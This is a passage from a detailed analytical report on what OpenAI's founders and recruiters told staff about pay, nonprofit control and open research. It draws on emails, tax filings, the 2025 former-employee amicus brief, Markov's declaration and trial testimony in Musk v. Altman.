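| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year, offered verbally by Facebook | Founding-team terms of $275,000 plus YC stock |
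| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million a year, offered by Google | $1.9 million in 2016 |

Brockman was reporting what candidates had told him, and they had a reason to mention their highest offer. Zaremba's offer had not been put in a letter. The figures for OpenAI are more reliable, and Schulman's $275,000 matches the founding-team salary in the email.

Schulman thought he could easily get DeepMind up to $300,000, so he gave up little or no pay by joining OpenAI. Goodfellow received more from OpenAI in about nine months than he had in a year at Google, although Google might well have offered more to keep him. The filing data republished by Siviq divide his OpenAI pay into $208,243 of salary and a $600,000 bonus. The salary is about nine months' pay at the founding team's $275,000 rate, and the bonus equals the value of the stock that Google had been giving him each year.

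Sutskever gave up far more. The public emails do not include Google's offer, but Brockman referred in February 2016 to "the numbers they threw at Ilya", which supports the claim that the offer was exceptional. Sutskever told a reporter in 2018 that he had turned down offers "for multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). The $6 million he later mentioned in court is a little over three times his 2016 pay, so the two accounts are consistent.

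His OpenAI pay was still very high for a nonprofit. In 2016 he received a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus, more than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on staff that year. According to ProPublica, his pay fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018. He earned about $2.8 million over the three years, compared with the $18 million he would have earned if Google had kept paying him $6 million a year.

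The filings contain much less information about ordinary employees, because they list only officers, directors and the best-paid staff. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, and only 16 people received more than $100,000, though many had probably worked for only part of the year. The filings also appear to leave out the YC stock. OpenAI answered "no" to the form's question about equity-based pay, perhaps because YC had granted the stock in return for advice.

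### Whether a pay cut proves belief in the mission

A large pay cut is good evidence that a recruit wanted something at OpenAI more than the extra money, but much weaker evidence that it was the mission, because OpenAI also offered several other attractions.

A low salary at OpenAI did not rule out the hope of getting rich later. In his first message to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman proposed that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Brockman earned $175,000 in 2016, less than several people who worked under him. He also wrote in his journal about aspiring to $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported that his stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial in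 Musk's case.

Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion, but OpenAI had no shares in 2015, and nobody could have known that it would issue any. The later value of the founders' stakes is therefore not evidence that they expected such wealth. They did come to see forgone salary as something that might earn them equity. In August 2017, when they were discussing how to divide a planned for-profit company, Brockman argued that Sutskever had in some ways "contributed millions" by giving up what he could have earned at Google, according to notes taken by Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI.

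Colleagues were another attraction. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that when a company hires a star, it is also hiring "everyone they attract". A young researcher might have accepted a low offer to work with Sutskever, whatever the laboratory's legal form. That would have been sensible, since a few years on a strong team could raise their pay elsewhere.

Freedom in research also mattered to recruits. *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, published by Wired in 2016, reported that the "borderline crazy" offers Zaremba received from other companies had put him off. The article describes OpenAI as offering research aimed at the future instead of at products and quarterly earnings, and says staff would eventually be able to share most of that research. (Sutskever had privately written in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open as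 it got closer to building AI.) Zaremba's account is some of the better evidence that something other than money attracted people, because he gave it within months of joining. But freedom from quarterly targets appeals to most scientists, including those who have no view about who should control AI.

OpenAI presented its staff as idealists. An undated version of its "About" page, probably from late 2017 or soon after because it mentions 60 full-time staff, describes them as dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". The page shows how OpenAI wanted to appear to future recruits, but it isn't independent evidence of why anyone had joined.

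The recruits' later choices don't settle the question either. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, Abbeel left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, moved to Tesla. All three left in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so the nonprofit structure was not enough to keep them. Many of those who stayed past 2019 held equity by then, which gave them a financial reason to remain.

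Joining for the mission would not show that a recruit had been promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Sutskever gave up millions of dollars a year to join, the largest sacrifice on record, and he testified that there was never such a promise. His testimony is limited evidence because he was a founder who helped make the pitch, he has a huge stake in the company, and the trial concerned promises to Musk. But it does show that someone could make that sacrifice without believing that OpenAI's structure was guaranteed.

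### Equity after 2019

OpenAI's capped-profit company let staff hold equity and also became their employer, so researchers who had joined a nonprofit now worked for a company it controlled. In 2019 the nonprofit paid Sutskever and Brockman $29,167 each, equal to two months' salary at $175,000 a year, and related organisations paid the rest of their pay.

OpenAI staff held their stakes indirectly. A standard departure letter from the company (2024) refers to "units" in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which stopped vesting on an employee's last day. Because these units could become extremely valuable, the company later had leverage when it asked departing employees to sign exit agreements.

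When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. These terms are more explicit about the mission than anything in the surviving offer materials from 2015. A former employee could fairly cite the announcement as evidence that OpenAI put the Charter's priority in writing to its staff.

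As OpenAI described it, though, the wording mainly protected the company. Employees acknowledged that they might lose money if the Charter required it, which is different from giving them a right to enforce the Charter or promising that the nonprofit would always be in control. The YC stock had offered researchers hired in 2016 a possible gain that did not depend on what OpenAI built. The units instead let those hired after 2019 gain, up to the cap, from OpenAI's commercial success.

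## Nonprofit control: company records and the 2025 brief by former employees

Neither Brockman's 2015 note to candidates nor the launch announcement committed anyone to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Evidence of what staff later heard about control comes partly from emails and announcements from 2017 to 2023. These preserve the exact words, but many were exchanged between founders and never reached a candidate. Evidence also comes from a 2025 brief in which twelve former employees described what recruiters and managers had told people, though they were looking back over several years and in the middle of a dispute.

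### The abandoned for-profit of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders no longer assumed that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but might no longer be. Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later he sent Musk a proposal for OpenAI to be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit company, doing research and building hardware, from 2018. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

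OpenAI had about 55 staff that July, and they knew about at least some of the negotiations that followed. Altman later complained to Zilis that Brockman and Sutskever had kept the whole team informed during the talks, which he thought was distracting. The talks collapsed on 20 September, when Musk told his co-founders either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, "almost everyone has been told" over the previous day that OpenAI had given up the for-profit plan.

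So staff heard something definite about OpenAI's structure in September 2017. But Zilis was relaying Altman's account, and she recorded neither who spoke to the team nor what they said. Telling staff that a plan was off also didn't commit anyone to reject the next one. The staff of 2017 had just watched their leaders negotiate for six weeks over a replacement for the nonprofit, so they had better reason than anyone hired later to know that the structure could change.

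The prospect of donations was one reason to stay a nonprofit. According to the same email, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also mentioned that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, a director of OpenAI by 2019, had disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI dropped it.

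Roytburg (2026) reports in *Musk vs. Altman* that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting on 6 November 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that Brockman afterwards wrote in his private notes that if they were setting up a "b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie". Those notes concern assurances to Musk and do not show what anyone told employees.

### "Try our best to remain a non-profit"

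On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that evening with a plan for the next three years. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. His list of what OpenAI had to do to keep it began with "Try our best to remain a non-profit", because AI was going to shake up society and "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He also wanted more work on safety, impartial advice to governments and a reputation for serving the research community.

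Much of Brockman's email is about hiring, though he didn't explicitly describe the moral high ground as a way to recruit. He wanted OpenAI to have 100 staff by the end of 2018 and 900 by the end of 2020. He reported that it was losing people "pretty much only on comp" and that he had gone back to recruiting as he had in the early days. If pay was the weak part of the offer, OpenAI's moral standing had to make up for it, and Brockman thought that standing depended on remaining a nonprofit.

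The phrase "try our best" describes an effort, which can fail even if it is honest. In the same email, Brockman gave a reason to expect failure when he wrote that wealthy people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI but a "very large appetite" for investing in it. He added that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

Altman had considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public. In January he told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and that he planned to consult the whole staff in confidence because "it's really important we get buy-in". Musk refused to support the offering, and the founders dropped it. By 25 March, according to Zilis, Altman was designing a way for large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. On 23 April she reported that he had settled on equity with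 a fixed maximum return, in an unusual subsidiary, and hoped to begin raising money within four to six weeks.

Altman was therefore already planning to bring in investors before OpenAI published its Charter that April, which may explain why the Charter does not require OpenAI to be a nonprofit. In the draft he sent to Musk on 2 April, OpenAI warned that it expected to need "substantial resources" and committed to minimising conflicts of interest among its employees and "stakeholders". Both passages fit an organisation that expected to have shareholders of some kind.

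In the summer of 2018, OpenAI was an ordinary nonprofit, but its best-known leader was arranging for it to take investment. No public record shows whether recruiters mentioned this. A recruiter who said only that OpenAI was a nonprofit would have told the truth but left out something many candidates would have wanted to know. The plan kept the nonprofit's board in charge, so the omission would have mattered less to candidates who cared mainly about who made the decisions than to those who objected to having investors at all.

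### What the company told its staff in 2019

In a blog post on 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that its new capped-profit company "is controlled by OpenAI Nonprofit's board". This was the most formal statement about control that OpenAI made to its employees, who numbered about 100. The draft that Altman had sent to Musk on 6 March also refers to a provision in the company's paperwork specifying that the nonprofit "retains control". Staff who took equity signed that paperwork.

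The announcement also served as a recruiting text. Its draft ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and says OpenAI needed the money partly to attract and keep talented people by offering "startup-like equity". The draft also says OpenAI had not simply become a for-profit company because "we were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". A candidate who accepted that explanation would naturally conclude that ending nonprofit control would also mean giving up the mission.

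The published version had stronger language about commitment than the draft of 6 March. It added a declaration that OpenAI was committed to its mission "legally and personally", however the world might change. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quoted this language against the company six years later. The declaration reads like a promise and explicitly covers the future, but the commitment is to the mission. The announcement presents nonprofit control as a fact about the new company, and as one of several "checks and balances" meant to keep the mission first.

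### Altman's explanations in public

Altman often explained the reasons for the structure in public, where recruits could read or hear them. *Not for Private Gain* collects several examples. In 2017 he said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In 2020, after the capped-profit company had taken on investors, he said that if OpenAI succeeded it might capture an almost unimaginable amount of wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In 2022 he described the 2019 change as an attempt to preserve "as much as we could" of what was special about the nonprofit approach.

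In 2017 he ruled out working for shareholders, but in 2022 he described a compromise and explained that OpenAI had needed more money than donors would give. Anyone who joined in 2022 after listening to him would have known that OpenAI had already changed its structure once when it needed capital.

The most detailed account came in May 2023, when Altman testified to the United States Senate. He said that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and then explained how:

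- The nonprofit was the principal entity and fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary.
- Each director had a legal duty to further the nonprofit's mission, and its main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".
- Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity.
- "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees.
- AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

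Nearly all of this describes the structure as it stood that week, so later changes could not make it false. The exception is "ensures", because a structure can ensure something over time only if it stays in place, and Altman did not say it would. He was assuring senators, not job candidates, but a researcher choosing between laboratories that summer would have found few more authoritative descriptions of what made OpenAI different. Nineteen months later the company published its plan to end nonprofit control.

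### The twelve signatories

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file an amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman*: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Gretchen Krueger, Carroll Wainwright, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Girish Sastry, Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Richard Ngo and Jeffrey Wu. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor.

Most of the twelve former employees had worked in AI safety, policy or alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). They were the people at OpenAI most likely to care about claims about nonprofit control. Their experience may not generalize to engineers who joined to build products.

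NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* reports that the twelve former employees worked at OpenAI at various times from 2018 to 2024. Press accounts give only this combined range, so we can't match each person to a version of the company. But none of the twelve was on staff in September 2017, when OpenAI's leaders told the team that the for-profit would not go ahead, and none can be a direct witness to the 2015 pitch. Their evidence is mainly about the capped-profit years, when the nonprofit controlled a company that had investors.

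Some of the twelve were already critics of OpenAI, so the group was not a random sample of former staff. Kokotajlo and Saunders had accused the company of a "reckless" race for dominance, Krueger had called for more accountability, and Wainwright had said that nobody should trust its promises to do the right thing later. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, twelve days after the filing, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry also signed the open letter to the attorneys general. People who campaign together have usually compared their recollections, so the brief is weaker evidence than testimony from twelve people who had each come forward alone.

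### What they said about recruiting

In their central factual claim, the twelve wrote that in conversations with candidates "it was common to cite" OpenAI's form of governance as a "critical differentiating factor" from rivals, including Google and Anthropic, and as an important reason to join. The full sentence appears in All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*. That site seems to have rewritten a TechCrunch story and would be a poor source by itself, but better sources support the substance. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reports that, according to the signatories, the structure helped with recruitment, many employees joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them, and executives repeatedly stressed the structure's importance to that mission.

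Anthropic was founded in 2021, so recruiters cannot have compared OpenAI with it before then, though they could have made the comparison with Google at any time. At least part of what the twelve described therefore happened between 2021 and 2024, after OpenAI had taken investors' money and the group behind Anthropic had left. Candidates who cared about safety could now also consider Anthropic, and OpenAI could point out that no nonprofit controlled it.

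"It was common to cite" could describe what the signatories heard as candidates, what they told candidates as interviewers, or both. If they were the interviewers, they are good witnesses to the pitch because they know exactly what they said. But a researcher who interviews candidates can't commit the board to anything, and the pitch would then have come partly from the people who now complain about it.

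The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some employees had turned down offers from competitors, including Google and Anthropic, because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's development of AI ethical. A declined offer is useful evidence because it suggests that the person relied on their beliefs about OpenAI, and because the offer letter would have a date on it. The coverage includes no names, dates or amounts. It also doesn't establish whether the belief came from a recruiter, the 2019 announcement, a newspaper or somewhere else.

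The twelve also said that at a company-wide meeting in late 2020, Altman told staff that the nonprofit's governance and oversight were vital to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gain. Reports differ on the word for "vital". Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) uses "critical" and All Global News uses "paramount", though both seem to derive from TechCrunch. The difference hardly affects the meaning, but these are journalists' versions of a lawyer's version of what employees recalled more than four years later. No recording or slides that would settle the wording are public.

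Even so, this is the filing's strongest evidence about OpenAI's leaders. It has a named speaker with authority, an approximate date and an audience of the entire staff, and OpenAI could easily have contradicted the account if it was wrong. But the audience already worked there, so Altman's remarks are evidence of why employees might have stayed and what they might have later told candidates. The remarks don't show what anyone told those employees before they joined.

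The filing mixes claims like these with arguments about the law and predictions about the future.

| What the twelve said | What kind of claim it is | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters often cited the governance structure as a reason to choose OpenAI | Fact, first-hand for any signatory who took part in such a conversation | 2018 to 2024; the comparison with Anthropic only from 2021 |
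| Altman told staff that nonprofit oversight was vital | Fact, first-hand for anyone who attended | Late 2020 |
| Some employees turned down rival offers because of the nonprofit | Fact, first-hand only for those who did so | 2018 to 2024; offers from Anthropic only from 2021 |
| People inside OpenAI treated the Charter's commitments as binding | Partly observation, partly interpretation | From April 2018 |
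| Ending nonprofit control would "fundamentally violate" the mission | Legal argument | The plan of December 2024 |
| Ending it would "breach the trust" of employees and donors | Moral and legal argument | The plan of December 2024 |
| A company run for shareholders would cut corners on safety | Prediction | The future |

Former OpenAI employees are well placed to report what colleagues said to candidates, but they have no special authority on whether a corporate conversion would violate a charity's purpose. Readers can judge their argument on that question without trusting them.

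The most developed of these arguments concerns the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Keeping that promise would mean giving up an enormous commercial opportunity. A board whose only duty is to humanity could accept that loss. The twelve argued that shareholders in control of the company would have every incentive to do "exactly the opposite" and race to catch up, so OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to keeping the promise. This reasoning about incentives is sound, but it doesn't prove that a public benefit corporation would break the promise, since its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. *Not for Private Gain* noted that OpenAI had not publicly said whether the new corporation would honour the Charter at all.

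This argument links the Charter to nonprofit control, which staff heard about separately. All Global News reports that the twelve said OpenAI consistently presented the Charter's commitments as binding, but the Charter contains no commitment to nonprofit control. A binding Charter implies a promise that the nonprofit would stay in charge only if the Charter's commitments would be worthless without that control. Many employees evidently accepted this reasoning, but it was their own inference, or Lessig's, unless a recruiter made it for them.

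### Markov's declaration

Markov attached a three-page declaration to the filing. Because he made it under penalty of perjury, it carries more weight than the brief on anything he saw or heard. Its best-known passage, however, is about what OpenAI's leaders had intended. He wrote that he "realized the charter had been used as a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic people "while providing no real check" on the company's growth. The plan to restructure had further convinced him that OpenAI had used its Charter and mission "all along as a facade" to manipulate staff and the public.

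Markov reached this view because of the company's exit agreements. Departing staff had to agree never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, and documents with his signature then came to light, according to The Decoder. Markov concluded that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the agreements and was "a person of low integrity". Markov reasoned that if Altman would lie about that, Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including whether he meant what he said about the Charter.

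Each step in Markov's reasoning moves further from what he witnessed. He could observe what Altman told staff about the exit agreements. Altman's signature on a document is good evidence that he had the chance to know what was in it, though executives do sign papers they haven't read closely. Even if Altman lied about the agreements in 2024, that wouldn't show he was insincere when OpenAI published the Charter in 2018. OpenAI could have used the Charter as a facade "all along" only if several people, including Sutskever and Brockman, shared that intention. Markov's statement that he felt deceived is credible and supports distrust of Altman's later assurances, but it is not evidence of a plan to deceive recruits.

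He had possible motives both to harm OpenAI and to protect it, since he had joined Anthropic but told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, which a win for Musk could devalue. He wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". He wanted the nonprofit to keep control, regardless of who was suing.

### OpenAI's reply

The company answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would not change. It said it was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, like xAI and like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

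This reply didn't address the complaint. The twelve had objected that the nonprofit would no longer be in charge, not that OpenAI planned to abolish it. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have survived as a wealthy shareholder, so the company could truthfully say that the nonprofit wasn't going anywhere while preparing to end its control.

The comparison with Anthropic is also awkward because, if the twelve are right, OpenAI's recruiters had spent years telling candidates that its structure made it a better choice than Anthropic. A spokesperson was now defending the new structure on the grounds that Anthropic had the same one. Twelve days later, in answer to the open letter, the company did identify one difference, saying that Anthropic and xAI "do not support a nonprofit". That difference concerns where some of the money would go, so it would not reassure a recruit who had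 cared about who made the decisions.

OpenAI had a more substantial case for the change itself. According to Reuters' summary, the case was financial. Investors would not put in enough while the nonprofit kept its controlling role, a $40 billion funding round depended on completing the transition by the end of the year, and the nonprofit would own a stake that grew with the company and could pay for charitable work. These reasons might have justified ending nonprofit control, but they don't resolve the complaint of someone who says the company recruited them by promising to keep it, because a promise is supposed to hold even when breaking it becomes attractive.

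In the statements that Goldman, Reuters and NBC San Diego published, OpenAI did not deny that recruiters had used the structure as a selling point, or that Altman had praised it at the 2020 meeting. Companies often say as little as they can during a lawsuit, so this is only weak support for the twelve former employees' account. But the claim was easy to deny, and it fits OpenAI's 2019 announcement and Altman's 2023 testimony. It would be surprising if OpenAI had described its governance to the Senate as a safeguard but never mentioned it to candidates.

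### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers did not accept the filing. In her ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss Musk's claims, she wrote that the proposed brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help the court understand the legal issues it had to resolve.

Her reason has to do with the stage of the case. Defendants who move to dismiss argue that the claimant would lose even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge therefore takes the alleged facts as given, as the California Supreme Court did with Lazar's, and decides only whether they amount to a claim the law recognises. Additional facts from outsiders, even accurate ones, can't affect that decision. An amicus brief is useful at that point if it explains the law, but much of what the twelve offered was an account of what people said at OpenAI.

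She had earlier accepted an amicus brief from Encode, an advocacy group, while considering whether to halt the conversion. The conversion's effect on the public was directly relevant to that decision, but much less relevant to a motion to dismiss. Timing may well explain why she accepted Encode's brief but not the other group's, although she did not say so.

Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief without finding that the twelve were wrong. She heard no evidence about their claims and didn't describe anything in the brief as false or unreliable. Because of the refusal, she didn't consider their statements, and OpenAI never had to answer them in detail. No court has rejected the claim about recruiting, but no opposing lawyer has cross-examined the twelve about it either, so it has about the same standing as a careful public statement by people who were in a position to know.

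### Sutskever's answer, and what "critical" commits anyone to

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever gave the most concise case for the other side: "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." Wang reports that he also denied there had ever been a promise to remain a nonprofit. Outside court, OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, described the testimony more narrowly, saying Sutskever had testified that nobody made promises "that could form the charitable trust" Musk was claiming. Savitt's description leaves room for other kinds of assurances to other people, and neither man was talking about what recruiters told candidates in 2021.

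Sutskever had spent months documenting Altman's conduct before voting to remove him in 2023, so he was not a friendly witness for Altman. His testimony also fits what he and Brockman told Musk in September 2017. They wrote that the goal of OpenAI was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they objected to a proposed for-profit because it could have given Musk absolute control, not because it was a for-profit. Sutskever saw the nonprofit structure as a way to prevent that danger, and other structures might prevent it too.

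The former employees accept that the structure was a means. They disagree about whether OpenAI could replace it. Their position amounts to a short argument:

1. OpenAI is bound by its mission and its Charter.
2. Nonprofit control is critical to carrying them out.
3. Therefore OpenAI must keep nonprofit control.

The company's statements support the first two steps. It declared itself committed to the mission "legally and personally" in 2019, and if the twelve former employees are right, Altman and the recruiters repeatedly called nonprofit control critical. No leader explicitly states the third step to staff in any document or witness account quoted in the press. But listeners could infer it, and the company had good reason to expect that they would.

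Sutskever's remark in effect denies the second step. OpenAI's leaders could also have believed in 2020 that the nonprofit's control was critical to the mission, and changed their minds by 2024 because they thought it was keeping out money the mission required. "This is critical to our mission" is normally a judgment about how things work, and people can revise such a judgment when circumstances change without having lied. But a company that uses it to persuade someone to turn down Google benefits from sounding committed while remaining free to reconsider.

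Jan Leike, who had resigned over how the company handled safety, criticised the restructuring plan. "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI," he wrote, adding that the nonprofit needed to uphold the mission. He was describing what he had understood the bargain to be, which organisational researchers call a psychological contract. He didn't say that anyone had promised him the nonprofit would stay in control.

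Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that Musk would struggle to show fraud without "an explicit promise" from his co-founders never to set up a for-profit subsidiary. An employee who wanted to hold OpenAI to lasting nonprofit control would need something similar, such as an email from someone with authority stating that the board would not give up control. No such promise to any recruit has appeared. The records instead contain a plan that the founders had dropped (September 2017), an intention to try (January 2018), a contractual term describing who was in control (2019) and a detailed account of the existing safeguards (2023).

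On this evidence, OpenAI very probably recruited people by telling them that a nonprofit controlled it and that this control mattered, from at least 2019 and quite possibly until its leaders began planning to end that control. It gave them good reason to expect the arrangement to last, but there is no good evidence that it promised them it would.

Even if OpenAI made a strict promise of nonprofit control, it has not formally broken it so far, because the Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. In the available descriptions of the recruiting pitch, the caps on profit were less prominent than nonprofit control, but Altman told the Senate that they rested on "binding legal commitments". OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025.

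## Open research: the public pitch and the private reservation

OpenAI also offered recruits openness, and put "Open" in its name. Openness can mean at least four things, and a laboratory can practice any one of them without the others.

| Meaning of "open" | What outsiders get | What OpenAI told recruits in 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing papers | A description of a method and its results | Staff could publish, and OpenAI encouraged them to |
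| Releasing code | Software that others can run and change | OpenAI would post code online |
| Releasing model weights | The numbers a neural network learns in training, which let others run the finished model | Nothing specific in the surviving statements |
| Sharing the benefits | Useful technology, or some of the wealth it creates | Everyone should benefit |

Papers matter most to a researcher's career because scientists get credit for what they publish and other employers judge them by it. Someone who spends three years on secret projects may have little to show at the next interview. The Fletcher School summarises OpenAI's original purpose as benefiting society by making its findings public and royalty-free, and the launch announcement, which was also a recruiting text, encouraged staff to publish. Model weights hardly came up, probably because a good university group at the time could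 train a similar model from the paper and the code.

Fan (2015) interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding recruit, for *Inside OpenAI* within days of the launch. Karpathy said that he had got into trouble at companies for sharing too much, and that OpenAI encouraged staff to publish, blog and tweet. He granted that Google and Facebook released software tools and published a good deal, but thought companies had little incentive to share and kept much of their work secret.

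Openness was not Karpathy's main reason for joining. "I joined mainly because I heard about who else is on the team," he said. When Fan asked about an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, Karpathy answered that "we are not obligated to share everything". He called the company's name a misnomer in that sense, though he said its spirit was to share by default.

### The email of 2 January 2016

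Two weeks later, OpenAI's founders discussed the same question in private after Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, wrote to Musk about interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had praised open-source AI. Hassabis warned that openness was no "panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a Slate Star Codex essay that set out some of them. His name was blacked out in earlier copies of the thread but appears in the trial exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

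Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. The essay dealt with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too fast for people to correct it. Sutskever replied within an hour that if this can happen, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

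He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to that goal. He said the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. He may have been agreeing with all of this or only with the general idea. The exhibit contains no reply from Altman or Brockman, who were copied in.

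Sutskever argued that the laboratory should become less open later for safety reasons, but that staying open in the meantime would help it recruit. He didn't suggest telling candidates anything false, and he gave no date for the change. He was also writing a quick reply on a Saturday morning, not setting out a company plan. But he helped lead the laboratory and recruit for it, and he wrote as if the eventual change were obvious.

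The first team had joined the month before the email was sent, so it can't show what the founders were thinking when they hired that team. It is more relevant to later offers, such as the one OpenAI made to Tulloch that February. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an older message, from June 2015, in which Altman told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". The founders therefore had reservations before they hired anyone.

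OpenAI itself made Sutskever's email public. In a post answering Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted it to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation stops just before the awkward clause about recruitment, but OpenAI did not hide that clause. The company also released the underlying emails, and VentureBeat quoted the clause in full.

### What the founders said in public

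The research team also took questions on Reddit in January 2016. Futurism republished the best answers and reminded readers that OpenAI was hiring. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's strategy "today" was to publish papers and release code, but that it would be "extremely thoughtful" about distributing any discovery that made it easy to build something malicious. He said "Open" meant wanting everyone to benefit from "the fruits of AI", which was almost exactly how he had defined it in private.

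When one user asked what OpenAI would do if openness conflicted with safety, Brockman replied that safety would take priority. The only goal the team considered "immutable" was to benefit humanity, he wrote, and "everything else is a tactic". He added that OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company as part of an important collaboration, though only very rarely. He also said OpenAI would be "open and transparent about any changes in approach", unless that seemed unsafe. That promise was more definite than anything the team said about how long it would keep publishing.

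In March a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a draft answer saying that giving research away seemed best in the short term, but "longer-term, this might not be the best approach", because it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied, "Sounds good". The answer Wired received may have differed from this draft. Wired's article said that OpenAI's researchers would eventually share most, and perhaps all, of their work with anyone who wanted it.

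Brockman made a much larger claim in the same answer, writing that "in all cases" OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". This promise is hard to test because "benefits" is ambiguous. If the benefits include profits, OpenAI stopped keeping the promise in 2019, when investors and staff became entitled to some of the profits. If he meant only that the technology would be good for the world, nobody could show that OpenAI had failed.

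### Whether the pitch misled recruits

Sutskever's bracketed remark about recruitment is the best evidence that open research helped OpenAI attract people, and it suggests that OpenAI shared its work partly for that reason. OpenAI was asking some researchers to accept less money than its rivals paid, partly in return for the freedom to publish. If its research director already expected to withdraw that freedom, candidates were accepting lower pay for something less durable than they may have thought.

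But the founders didn't hide the condition or the reason for it. A candidate who cared enough about publishing to turn down Google could have read the Reddit answers, and Karpathy had given a similar warning in December. Adopting a policy that helps with hiring also isn't dishonest. In 2016, Sutskever could have believed that sharing was good for science and attracted good people, but would one day become dangerous.

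His private email made the change sound more likely than his public statements did. On Reddit he said that OpenAI would be careful "if" it made a dangerous discovery. In the email he said that sharing less would make sense as OpenAI made progress, which was its aim. A candidate who read only the public answers would probably have expected OpenAI to keep sharing its work with a few exceptions, not to stop as it got close to its goal.

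So the founders probably didn't deceive candidates about whether openness was conditional, but they may have let them underestimate the chance that it would end. Settling this would require knowing what interviewers said, and the most useful evidence would be an email exchange from 2016 or 2017 in which a candidate asked, "Will I always be able to publish?" If Sutskever routinely told candidates what he had told Musk, the complaint would largely disappear, while a message advising interviewers to avoid the subject would make it much stronger. Neither kind of document seems to be public.

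The damage to the earliest recruits was limited, because OpenAI kept publishing for years and several of those recruits, including Karpathy, had left by the end of 2017. People who joined later or stayed longer were more likely to see the policy change.

### From the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI's most specific public commitment on openness appears on its "About" page from around late 2017, which linked to its job listings: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". OpenAI also wrote that it expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns".

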